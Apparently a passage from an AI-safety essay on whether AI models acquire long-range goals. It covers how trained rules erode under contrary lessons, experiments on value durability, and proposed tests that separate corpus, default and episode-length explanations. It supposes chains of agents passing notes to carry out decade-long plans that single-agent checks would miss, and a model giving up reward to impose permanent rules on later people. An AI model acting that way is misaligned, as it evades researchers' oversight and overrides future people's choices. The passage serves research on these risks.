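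(m + 1) / (n + m + 2)

After 100 lessons in good conduct and 100 contrary lessons, the learner has a one-half chance of breaking the rule on a given occasion. But the learner is more likely than not to break it at least once within the first 12 contrary lessons. For a large number n of lessons in good conduct, the number of contrary lessons needed to make a violation more likely than not is about √(2n ln 2), so quadrupling n only doubles it.

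Brennan and colleagues also tested small neural networks. One network kept training on its whole history while it received the contrary lessons. After about 139 lessons in each situation and 21 contrary ones, it broke the rule 12% of the time, close to the formula's prediction. Similar networks that trained only on the newest example broke it more than 97% of the time after three or four contrary lessons. These networks are far simpler than language models, and the robustness that Ji and colleagues reported suggests that large models may not forget so quickly.

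For a goal about posterity, m should count only the episodes in which serving later people reduces the model's reward. A million tasks with no bearing on posterity might add nothing to m. However, training a language model in one situation can change its behavior in others, so training it to finish every task quickly could also make it disregard whatever comes afterwards.

Experiments on larger models have given mixed results. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught a model a set of values and then used reinforcement learning to reward behaviour that broke its rules. This eroded some of those values and left others largely intact. They also review other recent experiments, in which taught values sometimes survived further training and sometimes mostly disappeared.

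Reinforcement can make values more durable too. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for beneficial traits and then trained it on harmful examples. Its score on one test of alignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a version without that reinforcement. Because the second version had received no comparable training, the researchers could not tell whether rewarding good traits made the difference or whether any large amount of reinforcement would have had the same effect.

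The corpus argument also assumes that models will continue to learn mainly from human text. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, expects a new kind of system that does not begin by imitating people. Even if pretraining remains, he expects reinforcement learning to have a growing influence on what models do. He also thinks that people absorb culture because innate drives make them want to, such as a drive to copy those they admire. A system without such drives could read everything Parfit wrote and learn what he thought without adopting his views. If Byrnes is right, the corpus argument may hold for present language models but fail for their successors, and the human case would be a poor guide to any system without those drives.

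### Long-range action without long-range goals

Long-range goals may also be rarer in human history than they appear, because institutions often continued a founder's work after the founder and the motive were gone. One person who sincerely cares about the year 2400 is enough to show that such goals are possible. But if most lasting endowments were created for near-term reasons, they are poor evidence that minds commonly develop long-range goals, and so give little reason to expect such goals in models.

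AI agents could act for the long term in the same way. Suppose each agent in a long series reads its predecessor's notes, follows any standing instructions and leaves notes for the next. Each might care only about its own task, yet together they could carry out a plan over decades. Researchers who looked for beyond-episode goals in a single agent would find none. The notes might also change the agents' motives. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* suggests that such notes could gradually turn agents that want reward now into agents that also want it in later episodes.

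### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Carlsmith proposes training models on episodes of different lengths, before they understand that they are in training, and then testing how far ahead they look. One test could be whether a model trained on ten-minute episodes would give up some gold coins now for more coins next week. The experiment would show whether episode length affects a model's horizon. But if all the models were pretrained on the same corpus, the experiment would not show what the corpus contributed.

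Researchers could test this by training similar models on different corpora and then giving them all identical short episodes. Tice and colleagues came close to this design, but their post-training used example conversations and comparisons between answers, without reinforcement learning. They also tested how AI systems behave, not how far into the future the systems' goals extend.

Researchers could train one model on a corpus in which many people endorse goals for distant centuries, and another on a corpus that describes the same centuries and projects without anyone endorsing them. The second corpus would still need to mention the far future, because a model that had never read about the year 2400 might be unable to form a goal about it, and its short horizon would then reflect ignorance rather than a lack of concern. The researchers would also repeat the experiment with longer episodes.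 The three explanations predict different results.

| Where long horizons come from | Corpus endorses distant goals | Corpus only describes the distant future | Effect of longer episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals have no time limit by default | Long horizon | Long horizon | Little |
| The model adopts goals from its corpus | Long horizon | Short horizon | Little |
| Episodes set the horizon | Short horizon | Short horizon | Horizon lengthens |

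Mixed results are quite likely, since more than one of these explanations could be partly right.

If the corpus did matter, researchers could then add episodes in which helping later people reduces the model's reward, and count how many it takes before the model stops helping. Brennan and colleagues propose a similar experiment on rules of conduct. They would train a language model first with human feedback and then on tasks alone, repeat this in the opposite order, and vary how much of its earlier training the model keeps practising. Applied to goals about later people, the same method would show whether a goal fades during ordinary short tasks or only when keeping it reduces reward.

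A long horizon would still not prove that the model cared about anyone. It might give up reward so that people in 2400 have clean water, or so that they still have to follow its rules. Researchers could test the motive by offering it a choice between a plan that fixes the rules permanently and one that lets later people change them and leaves those people better off. A model that gave up reward for the fixed plan would resemble Roger Holme with his permanent timetable of Masses.
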